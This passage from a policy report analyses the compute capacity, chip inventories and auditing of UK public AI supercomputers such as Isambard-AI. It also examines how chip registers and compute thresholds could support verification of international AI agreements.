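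In the April 2026 answer recorded by UK Parliament, the minister repeated the twentyfold pledge but gave the capacity in chips. Those counts hadn't changed since launch, so there was no progress by that measure. Chip counts and computing power will also diverge as chips improve. Twenty times the original 6,472 chips would be about 129,000, but newer models could reach 420 exaflops with far fewer.

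### How a change of number format could help to meet the target

The roadmap defines an exaflop as a quintillion calculations per second. It doesn't state how many bits each number has, or whether the figure assumes sparsity. But the official 21 matches only the 8-bit speed of Isambard-AI's superchips with sparsity counted:

3,958 teraflops × 5,448 = 21.6 exaflops

The table compares this with other formats and shows how many GH200s it would take to reach 420 exaflops in each.

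| Number format | Isambard-AI (exaflops) | GH200s needed for 420 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 21.6 | 106,000 |
| 8-bit | 10.8 | 212,000 |
| 16-bit | 5.4 | 424,000 |

Bristol's documents mix these conventions. In his slides, Gilham gives phase 2 a speed of 10.4 exaflops, which matches 8-bit numbers without sparsity, but he gives a four-chip node about 16,000 teraflops, which matches 8-bit numbers with sparsity. The University of Bristol says the 5,280 chips in phase 2 deliver "over 21" exaflops, although they reach only 20.9 even with sparsity.

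The launch announcement makes a larger error in claiming that everyone in the UK would need 85,000 years to do what the AIRR does in one second. At one calculation per person per second, 68 million people would need about 10,700 years to match one second at 23 exaflops, about an eighth of the time claimed. Someone may have multiplied by eight because the calculations use eight-bit numbers.

The format will matter more as the AIRR grows, because many newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, typically at twice their 8-bit speed. Suppose the government adds 399 exaflops to reach 420 but measures the new chips at 4 bits. On the original 8-bit measure, the new chips would add only about 200 exaflops, and the AIRR would have grown about tenfold. DSIT could still report that it had met the target.

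This could easily happen with Sunrise. Its 6.76 exaflops come to 10.06 petaflops per GPU. AMD lists that speed for the MI355X both at 8 bits with sparsity and at 4 bits without it, and the government didn't specify in its release which it meant. The heterogeneous supercomputer will be even harder to compare, because DSIT plans to spend £400 million of its budget on specialised inference hardware, and inference often uses short number formats.

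Researchers who can run their models at 4 bits do get more work from each chip, but a 2030 figure in one number format is not directly comparable with a 2025 figure in another. DSIT could avoid this problem by publishing the number format and the count of each chip model, or by using total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure, which stays the same if halving the bits doubles the speed. The twentyfold target is about 1.7 billion TPP.

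Press reports can add further confusion by dropping "AI" from the unit, as Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection* did. The National Audit Office writes that the Edinburgh machine will reach one exaflop only in the best case. That figure uses the 64-bit standard for scientific simulation, on which Isambard-AI scores about 0.2 exaflops. A reader who treated the two units as the same might conclude that the AIRR will be 420 times as powerful as the national supercomputer.

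### Checking the target against money and demand

The roadmap allots "over £1 billion" to the expansion, or about £2.5 million for each of the 399 extra exaflops, including any money spent on cloud services. The government would therefore have to pay about 70% less per exaflop than in the Bristol contract and about 60% less than for Sunrise. Better chips could account for much of that reduction over four years. Measuring exaflops in a lower-precision number format could account for the rest even if hardware prices didn't fall, so auditors have good reason to ask about the format early.

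Progress so far is modest. According to *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, £36 million was to increase capacity at Cambridge sixfold. If Dawn provides about 1.4 exaflops, the difference between the combined figure of 23 and Isambard-AI's 21.6, the upgrade would bring the AIRR to around 30 exaflops, or 7% of the target.

Twentyfold growth may also fall short of demand. Salmon reports a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that UK demand for AI computing will rise about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion H100 hours a year to 1.1 trillion. In the same study, Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand for advanced computing.

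Those figures are hard to reconcile, because Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year, and 15% of 33 billion hours would take about 100 machines of its size. The 15% probably describes the surveyed users' answers rather than a share of all the hours, and those users were disproportionately people who already used national facilities. An auditor can find this kind of mismatch from a chip count alone, without knowing when the chips were bought.

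There is better evidence of pressure on the AIRR itself. TechRadar's article reports that start-ups requested more than 67 million GPU hours from Sovereign AI in three months. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that many hours, even if it had no other users.

### How many chips an inspector needs to check

For a physical inventory, an inspector takes a list of the chips that should be in the machine and looks for discrepancies, such as an empty slot or the wrong serial number. Checking a random sample is usually enough to detect a large problem. Suppose the list has *N* chips, *D* of them are missing, and the inspector checks *n*. The chance that the first chip is present is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. If it is, the chance for the second is (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying all *n* fractions gives the chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance of finding at least one discrepancy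 is therefore:

P = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A good approximation gives the sample size directly:

*n* ≈ [1 − (1 − P)^(1/*D*)] × [*N* − (*D* − 1)/2]

If 54 of Isambard-AI's 5,448 superchips (about 1%) were missing, an inspector would need to check 293 to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss. The sample size is [1 − 0.05^(1/54)] × 5,421.5 = 292.6, rounded up.

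| Missing superchips | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 272 (5%) | 59 |
| 54 (1%) | 293 |
| 10 | 1,410 |
| 5 | 2,455 |
| 1 | 5,176 |

Sampling can therefore detect large losses with few checks, but it often misses small ones. If a thief took five superchips, a check of about 700 would have an even chance of missing the theft. To find a loss that small, Bristol would do better to read every superchip's identifier by software and investigate any superchip that doesn't respond.

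If 54 or more chips were missing, an inspector who checked a sample of 293 would have at least a 95% chance of noticing, but a clean sample doesn't prove that every chip is present.

The inspector may prefer to choose whole nodes and check all four superchips in each. The number of nodes to check then depends on how the missing chips are distributed. If the 54 came from 54 different nodes, checking a random 73 of the 1,362 nodes would give 95% confidence. If someone removed whole nodes, only 14 would be affected, and the inspector would need to check about 260. A cautious inspector should plan for the second case. This adds less work than it appears to, because 293 superchips chosen individually would be spread over about 270 nodes anyway.

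If checking each node took 15 minutes, 260 nodes would take 65 hours. Taking each one out of service for an hour would cost 1,040 GPU hours, a tiny fraction of what the machine supplies in a year. (Both times are assumptions.)

### Random selection and a trusted list

All of these figures depend on random selection. An inspector who checked every superchip in one of Isambard-AI's twelve large cabinets would examine 440, well over 293. But if all 54 missing chips came from a single cabinet, the inspector would have a one-in-twelve chance of picking it. If the operator chose the cabinet, the chance could be zero. The inspector should draw the sample on site, without warning, and ask the operator not to move any hardware until the check is over.

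The list of chips matters as much as the sample drawn from it. If someone in Bristol removed 54 superchips and then compiled the list from what was left, the inspector would find every chip on it. A trustworthy list has to predate the loss and come from someone who couldn't quietly edit it afterwards. HPE's delivery or factory-test records would work, as would an early copy of the university's equipment database held by UKRI. The inspector should also pick some chips from the cabinets and look them up on the list, because checking only from the list to the cabinets would not reveal an unrecorded chip.

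An inspector using an old list of serial numbers also needs an up-to-date repair log to tell repairs from thefts. At the replacement rate seen on the Delta system in Illinois, Isambard-AI would have about 125 replacement superchips after five years. A sample of 293 would then include six or seven serial numbers that didn't match the original list, all because of repairs.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every discrepancy. Copied labels could defeat a visual check, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, but a cryptographic identity check is much harder to fool. If the inspection caught only half of the fakes, the sample for 54 missing chips would have to grow from 293 to about 585.

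### What public auditors have found

The National Audit Office examined government research infrastructure in March 2026 and found that UKRI had no central registry of the performance and condition of what it funds. UKRI replied that the information exists but its research councils hold it separately. Three months later, DSIT gave Parliament much the same answer about chip dates.

This makes DSIT's missing dates look like part of a general habit, but it isn't direct evidence about the AIRR. The auditors' six case studies included ARCHER2 but not Isambard-AI or Dawn. The missing registry would have covered how well facilities work, not serial numbers. The auditors recommended that UKRI share good practice on monitoring "proportionately", but did not ask for an inventory of every component.

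Poor software may be part of the reason. The National Audit Office (2025) noted in an overview of DSIT's 2024–25 accounts that UKRI was running two major projects to fix inefficiencies in its old IT management systems. UKRI would find it hard to add a register of thousands of chips while in that position.

Auditors can learn a lot without component records, as one case in the March report shows. UKRI spent £46 million on upgrading a research aircraft and then decided to retire it. Of that, £9.5 million had gone on developing instruments that the project no longer planned to install. Auditors could find this from project budgets and progress reports alone, and the sum is larger than the value of most plausible chip thefts.

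### Whether chip-level records are worth the cost

Auditors can already answer most questions about value for money from system-level accounts, which can show what Bristol paid, when each phase opened and how much computing users received. Salmon reports that the government's consultants estimated a return of £6 for every pound of public spending on AI computing. That kind of estimate can be made without knowing which GPU did the work.

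A financial audit would also be unlikely to detect missing chips. Auditors set a threshold below which an error wouldn't change a reader's view of the accounts, often around 1% of spending. The National Audit Office puts UKRI's spending at £10 billion in 2024–25, so a 1% threshold would be about £100 million, more than half of the Isambard-AI contract. At the average contract price, 54 superchips are worth £1.7 million, far below that threshold.

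Depreciation makes the loss look smaller every year. The same 54 superchips would be worth about £700,000 in the accounts after three years of use, and nothing after five. Their resale value may not fall as fast, especially where export controls make chips scarce, so a chip with no value in the university's books could still be worth stealing. The Chinese contracts that C4ADS studied included A100s, a model first sold in 2020, and the average price of the restricted chips was about $30,000.

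The financial case for inspecting every chip each year is weak. Getting a list of serial numbers at acceptance is much easier to justify, because HPE or the university could produce one in about a day, and nobody can reliably recreate it after chips have gone missing.

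## How chip records help verify what computing was used for

Several thousand unrecorded superchips would be enough to train a powerful AI model. Governments that want to limit or inspect such training need a way to check what labs and other states do with their computers. Chip records can be used to calculate the most computing a cluster could have done in a given period, and they help inspectors look for undeclared clusters. Inspectors need other evidence to find out what the chips were actually doing.

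### From a chip count to a limit on training

Regulators measure the computing behind a model in FLOP. If one cluster works on one model, the total is:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a job achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. Isambard-AI has 5,448 superchips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

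5,448 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 2.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

That is about 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If the whole machine worked on a single model, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 54 days and 10²⁶ in about 18 months.

An inspector who suspects cheating needs a stricter limit, calculated by assuming 100% utilisation and a shorter number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major labs now appear to use 8-bit numbers to train models as well as to run them, and a GH200 works twice as fast with these numbers.

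| Assumptions for Isambard-AI | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 54 days | 537 days |
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 27 days | 268 days |
| 16-bit numbers, 100% utilisation | 21 days | 215 days |
| 8-bit numbers, 100% utilisation | 11 days | 107 days |

No real training run would match the last row, but the true limit is between the first and last rows, which differ by a factor of five. Working out the best utilisation a given job could achieve is an unsolved research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

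The calculation also needs a start date. Under Bristol's grant, phase 2 was due to be operational by 30 September 2024, but the university only began to power up those 5,280 superchips in the first week of June 2025. An inspector who relied on the planned date would count eight months of computing that never happened, about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. As with depreciation, recording the actual start date of each phase would prevent the mistake.

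### What the legal thresholds mean for a public cluster

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing a systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission and meet extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same threshold when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the log of the first training run may not cover the full total.

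These duties fall on the model's developer, so Bristol wouldn't acquire them by owning the computer, but a start-up that trained a large enough model there could. In practice, training a model with 10²⁶ operations is out of reach at Bristol. If Isambard-AI had done nothing but train one model since its launch in July 2025, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, it would still have been slightly short of 10²⁶ operations in early December 2026.

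Ordinary users fall far below both thresholds. An AIRR project with 10,000 GPU hours could do about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, so reaching the EU's threshold would take about 700 such projects. Larger public machines could reach both. On the same assumptions, JUPITER's 23,536 GH200s could reach 10²⁵ in 12 days and 10²⁶ in about four months. Argonne's planned Solstice system, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, could reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days if each GPU is worth about 2.5 H100s, the ratio in Epoch AI's data for the B200.

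A chip count can therefore be enough to show that a small cluster needs no further checks. The 168 superchips in Isambard-AI's phase 1 would have needed nearly five years to reach even 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator could have ignored them. For a cluster that could cross a threshold within weeks, the regulator has to find out what the chips were used for.

### Shavit's scheme

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The aim is to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips for training that breaks agreed rules. The scheme leaves consumer devices alone and tries to keep developers' models and data confidential. It has four parts:

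1. **A directory of chip owners.** It lists who has each high-end chip, starting from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.
2. **Logs kept by the chips.** From time to time, firmware on the chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
3. **Sampled inspections.** Inspectors pick chips from the directory and examine their logs. They don't need to see every chip, because a large training run leaves snapshots on many of them.
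4. **Training transcripts.** The developer keeps enough information about each run, such as the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, to show how it produced the weights in a snapshot. Inspectors can test this by repeating parts of the run.

Suppose a group at Bristol secretly trained a model using 10²⁵ operations. This would take about 7 million GPU hours, or about 800 of the superchips running for a year. If the logs covered the whole year, inspectors would need to check 19 randomly chosen superchips for a 95% chance of finding a snapshot of the model's weights. The group would then have to produce a training transcript that led to those exact weights. It should be hard to invent a transcript that gives the same weights when the training is rerun, but Shavit treats this as a technical problem that still needs work.

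The scheme depends on the directory, because inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't in it. If the group had instead used 800 superchips that HPE had delivered but nobody had listed, every log in the official sample would be clean. DSIT could not have supplied the Bristol entries for such a directory from its own files in 2026, though HPE or the university might have.

Shavit also acknowledged limits that critics still raise. Old chips lack the logging feature, small training runs could escape inspection, and better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips a dangerous model requires.

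### What later designs ask of a chip inventory

Designs from 2025 and 2026 rely less on any single mechanism. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, divide the problem into checking that declared uses of computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months, a definition that covers Isambard-AI but not a typical research group's servers.

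Organisations would have to declare both the clusters they own and what they do with them. Baker and colleagues describe a registry of individual chips as helpful but not necessary. An owner could declare the total number of chips in a cluster and let inspectors check it by other means. A government could therefore begin with system-level records like DSIT's.

Six proposed layers of evidence could each, if fully developed, verify compliance alone. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. The technical layers still need a lot of research, so whistleblowing and interviews could be ready first.

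A cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. Perfect logs at every declared cluster would be little use if a state could hide another data centre. Someone could also combine two smaller violations, for instance by doing half of a training run on hidden chips and half as an undeclared job in a known cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety margin. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors might look for anything above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each place.

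*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more practical use for the inventory. Inspectors would visit a data centre, use unique identifiers to confirm that the listed chips were there, and count them. They could also compare the site's electricity use with what those chips should draw. At 600 watts each, 1,000 unlisted superchips would add 0.6 megawatts to Isambard-AI's load, which should be noticeable at a site with a limit of five megawatts. If there were only 54 unlisted superchips, they would add about 0.03 megawatts, which normal variation could easily hide.

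*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with much stricter terms. Countries would accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use at declared clusters, and operators would declare their workloads. If the treaty's technical body couldn't be sure what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Other options include limiting the connections between chips, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, and limiting the number formats chips can use, to distinguish AI work from other computing.

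| Design | Role of the chip inventory | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* | A list from which inspectors choose chips | Chip logs and training transcripts |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A checklist for site visits and a basis for expected power use | Separate checks on the work itself |
| Baker and colleagues | Declared ownership, with a chip registry as an optional aid | Six layers, from chip features to whistleblowers |
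| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The total that inspectors must account for at each declared cluster | Declared workloads and continuous on-site checks |

These checks at declared sites would not find a well-hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, cites material ranging from prefabricated data-centre designs to a US intelligence primer on detecting physical signatures. An inventory could show how many chips are unaccounted for, which would help in deciding how hard to search.

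### Balancing production against declarations

The accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse:

unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips declared − chips lost − chips retired

A large remainder could mean that there are hidden clusters, that owners failed to report their chips, or that the production figure is wrong. Stolen chips should stay in the remainder, since someone may still be using them.

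Pilz and colleagues made this kind of comparison to estimate how much their dataset had missed. The missing 80–90% was not a sign of wrongdoing, because owners did not have to publish anything. Such a gap becomes suspicious only when owners are required to declare what they have.

Chip makers seldom publish exact sales, so outsiders have to estimate production. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using comments made to investors, and then divides each share by an estimated average price. The table gives the resulting figures from Epoch AI's *AI chip production* for H100s and H200s, along with the width of each range measured in Isambard-AIs. (This group presumably includes the GH200, which contains the same type of GPU.)

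| Quarter | Best estimate | 90% range | Width of range ÷ 5,448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 422,172 | 355,867–500,558 | 27 |
| Q1 2024 | 550,503 | 466,753–647,115 | 33 |
| Q2 2024 | 648,803 | 552,079–761,640 | 38 |
| Q3 2024 | 791,332 | 675,899–930,021 | 47 |
| Q4 2024 | 681,252 | 580,308–796,953 | 40 |
| Q1 2025 | 328,883 | 274,294–392,144 | 22 |
| Q2 2025 | 227,846 | 186,151–278,409 | 17 |

If owners had declared 600,000 chips from the second quarter of 2024 and reported none lost or retired, the best estimate of NVIDIA's sales would leave about 49,000 unexplained. At the low end of the range, owners would have declared 48,000 more chips than NVIDIA sold, while at the high end about 162,000 would be missing, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days. An inspector couldn't distinguish a harmless estimating error from a very large hidden cluster, and couldn't detect a cluster as small as Isambard-AI.

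NVIDIA is also the easiest company to check. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These figures are close for an outside estimate, but the Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips below Huang's figure, a gap more than four times Solstice's planned total.

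The first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was much less accurate, at 2.5 million chips, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. If Amazon had declared that number under a treaty, an inspector who trusted the early estimate might have accused it of hiding 1.1 million chips that didn't exist.

Estimates for China matter most to an agreement between rival powers, but they are even weaker. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 and Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. The gap of roughly 600,000 chips between the highest and lowest figures can't serve as evidence of hidden chips until it is clear what each figure includes.

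The other terms in the balance are uncertain too. At the replacement rate on the Delta system in Illinois, about 19,000 of 4.3 million Hopper GPUs would need replacing each year, more than three times the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI. Retirement is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold roughly 700,000 A100s in 2022 and that an NVIDIA chip typically lasts three to six years, so by late 2026 owners could have scrapped most of those A100s or hardly any. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. This makes little difference when measuring world capacity, but it could make a search for missing hardware useless.

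Replacing the production estimate with the makers' own shipping records would improve the balance most. A list of serial numbers would remove the uncertainty about average prices and let inspectors match individual chips. Inspectors would still need records of losses and disposals, and a way to check that the makers' lists were complete.

### Why a purchase date narrows the search

Epoch AI groups its production estimates into batches by time period, designer and chip type. To compare a declared cluster with a batch, an inspector needs to know roughly when the maker shipped its chips. Phase 2 of Isambard-AI reached Bristol sometime between mid-2024 and early June 2025, so its chips could belong to any of five quarterly batches, which total about 2.7 million chips. A delivery note from January 2025 would probably narrow that to the two batches around the new year, which total about 1 million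 chips. NVIDIA's shipping date would usually narrow it to one batch.

Matching by batch reveals errors that can cancel out in a grand total. Suppose owners forgot to declare 50,000 chips from 2024 and declared 50,000 chips from 2025 twice, perhaps because a cloud company and its customer both listed them. The overall remainder would be zero, but the yearly figures would show a shortage for 2024 and a surplus for 2025. Double counting could easily happen; India's official list, for example, may count resold capacity twice.

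Order dates are less helpful for this, because HPE probably ordered phase 2 well before NVIDIA had made all the chips. A shipment or delivery date is better, though a system integrator may hold chips in stock for months. The batch dates are also approximate. NVIDIA's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI converts them by assuming that sales were spread evenly within each period. An inspector should allow for neighbouring quarters and shouldn't treat a mismatch of a few weeks as suspicious.

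Manufacturing dates could also show which chips have a particular security feature. If chipmakers began adding verification logs to every new chip in 2028, for example, these dates would help inspectors identify which machines needed external sensors instead.

### Old chips, rented chips and unknown purposes

Even a perfect inventory records only computing capacity, not how people used it. The 9.3 million GPU hours that India had approved for 237 projects by August 2026 would amount to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if every hour were on an H100 at 40% utilisation. The chip records would be the same whether a single developer used all those hours to train one model, which would cross the EU's threshold, or the 237 projects split them evenly, which would leave each far below it.

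Supporters of verification generally accept this, so their designs add logs, sensors or interviews. Baker and colleagues argue that computing is still the best thing to count, because electricity has many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little space that people can easily hide them.

Renting makes it harder to tell from a chip's owner who is using it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use. A developer could rent from three cloud companies, each with an accurate inventory, without any of them seeing the whole job. Governments would have to combine the companies' customer records, although the US remote-access rule already pushes suppliers to ask who the users are. A developer might also spread training over many sites, each too small to stand out by its heat or power use. This would usually be slower than training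 at one site, but it could avoid a rule that applied only to large clusters.

Chips sold before a new register starts would make up a shrinking share of all computing power sold if recent growth continues. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the older chips' share would fall to about 16% after two years and 6% after three. That would still be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. About 32,500 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so 1% of that total could do it more than four times over in the same period. A register that left out existing chips would therefore be a poor safeguard for its first few years.

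### When better algorithms need fewer chips

The most serious recent challenge to compute thresholds came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the frontier developer Anthropic, published details of how the company had trained its Claude models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many took far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier, so the threshold that California already uses and New York has adopted would have missed them.

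On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing. One such plan would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than governments thought, an unmonitored cluster might already be large enough.

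Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied with a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the claim only for "most" of the year's Claude models. The strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may therefore have used more than 10²⁶. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that every frontier model now takes little computing to train. But it is only somewhat reassuring, because a model slightly behind the best can still be dangerous, and the computing needed to match today's best will probably fall. If it fell threefold a year (an assumed rate), a model that needs 10²⁶ now would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Isambard-AI could then train it in two months instead of 18.

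Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, lower than the 10²⁶ it described as a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and argued that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic still regards computing as an important basis for AI research.

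Kaplan's preferred measures include testing whether a finished model can evade monitoring, placing outside auditors inside companies, and delaying the internal use of new models to build their successors. These would catch a capable model even if it took little computing to build. But they require access to the developer, so they wouldn't find a secret project. Chip records are more useful for that, because a project that hides its model still needs hardware.

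Baker and colleagues had anticipated the general problem in 2025, writing that verification probably can't prevent a fixed level of capability forever, as chips become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. Its role would be to oversee the newest and most capable systems, so that governments could understand them and prepare defences before others caught up. If governments needed more time, they could slow the growth in computing with rules on making and buying chips, or on expensive experiments with algorithms, though Baker and colleagues call this option costly.

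This reply seems convincing for large chip inventories but much less so for fixed thresholds. Kaplan also showed that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training loss, a measure of how well the underlying model predicts text. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of model ability and its o3 scores 149, though their pre-training losses are almost the same. A limit on pre-training loss would miss that improvement. The chips used for the extra training would still appear in an inventory, as would those used for the experiments behind a better algorithm.

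Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would bring many more machines into scope. A developer can reach that in 90 days with about 3,250 H100s. The world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 was large enough for about 4,600 clusters of that size, compared with 460 that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so an agreement between those two countries could cover around four-fifths of it. At the lower threshold, Isambard-AI's 5,448 superchips would be worth declaring, but the agreement would cover them only if Britain joined.

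## How a register of chips could be built and what it would cost

A register for Isambard-AI would be a small database. It would start with 5,448 entries, one per superchip, and gain about 25 a year at the replacement rate seen on the Delta system. Collecting the facts from the organisations that hold them would be harder, because NVIDIA, HPE and the University of Bristol each handle only part of a chip's life.

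### What to record, and when

The register should be a list of dated events. If the operator only kept an up-to-date list of installed chips, each repair would overwrite the history that an auditor needs.

| Event | Who enters it | What they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Order | University | Contract, seller, model, quantity and date |
| Assembly | System integrator | Each chip's serial number, UUID and node |
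| Delivery | University | Date and delivery note |
| Acceptance | University, after checking the integrator's list | Date, and status "in service" |
| Failure | Operator | Date, fault, and status "failed" |
| Replacement | Operator and integrator's engineer | Both chips' serial numbers, node and date |
| Return or disposal | Integrator or recycler | Receipt with serial number, date and destination |

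Suppose one of the superchips is called A. When Bristol signs the contract, A may not exist yet, so the register holds only an order for a quantity of GH200s. HPE enters A's serial number and UUID when it builds A into a node, and the university later adds the delivery and acceptance dates. Two years later, A fails and can no longer report its UUID. The engineer reads the printed serial number and finds A's entry, because HPE recorded both identifiers at assembly. Superchip B goes into the same node, and B's entry lists A as the chip it replaced. A's entry stays open until HPE sends a receipt.

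If HPE replaces a whole four-chip board to fix one fault, three working superchips leave with the broken one, and all four need receipts. HPE might also repair chip A and install it for another customer. Chip A's last entry in Bristol should therefore read "returned to HPE" unless a recycler certifies that it destroyed the chip.

### Four places to keep it

| Design | What it answers | Who has to be trusted | Where it fails |
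|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause: supplier delivers a component list | Which chips arrived, from whom and when | The supplier | The first repair makes it out of date |
| Register kept by the host and open to auditors | Which chips are there now, and what happened to the others | The host | A dishonest host can edit it, and a busy one can neglect it |
| Central government register | What the state has paid for, across all its clusters | Every host that reports to it, and the department's own IT | Late reports, rented chips, and one target for hackers |
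| International register of chip owners | Whether any chips are unaccounted for worldwide | Chip makers, owners and other states | Countries or makers that don't take part |

The clause is the cheapest way to start, since HPE could compile the list while it tests the machine. It needs to be in the tender, because a supplier that has already won the contract can charge extra for paperwork or refuse to provide it. DSIT could still include such a clause for the supercomputer it plans to open in 2028.

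The host's register is the most useful of the four day to day, because only the host and its engineers know about a repair on the day it happens. A central copy of every entry would soon be out of date. DSIT could instead keep one row per delivery phase, with the model, quantity and seller, the order, delivery and acceptance dates, and the name of the person in Bristol who holds the remaining details. Two rows for Isambard-AI and a few for Dawn would have been enough to answer the parliamentary question.

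An international register would instead provide the list of owners that a scheme like Shavit's needs. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have a non-profit body receive a unique identifier for each relevant chip when the chip was made. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, argues that registration at manufacture would be fairly easy in the United States because NVIDIA and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Tracking later sales between two foreign owners would require a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rules, and US allies would probably object. The 95% figure leaves out chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own clouds, so a register based on sales would miss much of the world's computing power.

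### What US purchasing rules require

US defence contracts already require some contractors to trace electronic parts. Under the standard clause *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), a contractor that is neither the original manufacturer of a part nor an authorised supplier must have a process for tracking it from that manufacturer to the government's acceptance of the product. This applies even if the part is inside a larger assembly. A contractor that can't trace a part has to inspect, test and authenticate it. The contractor must also keep the documents, show them to the government on request, and put the same terms into most of its subcontracts.

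This clause might have produced no list in the Bristol contract, because HPE probably counts as an authorised supplier of NVIDIA's chips and would therefore be exempt from the tracing duty. The duty also ends at acceptance, so it wouldn't cover five years of repairs. The clause would be more useful to a university that bought a few servers from a small reseller.

A second US law bars federal agencies, from 23 December 2027, from buying electronic products that contain chips from three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, or from other companies that the US government links to certain foreign governments, including China's and Russia's (The National Law Review, *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*, 2026). A proposed rule with the detailed requirements, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), would require sellers to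 make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains and certify that they are offering no banned chips. If they found one after winning the contract, they would have 72 hours to report it.

The FAR Council, which writes the federal purchasing rules, also considered asking for proof such as a hardware bill of materials (a list of a product's components). It decided against this for now, citing the likely cost and how widely the industry uses such lists. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has offered a common format for them since 2023, but companies don't have to use it. Federal buyers will therefore have a certificate that a product contains no chips from certain makers, but they may still not have a list of the chips it contains.

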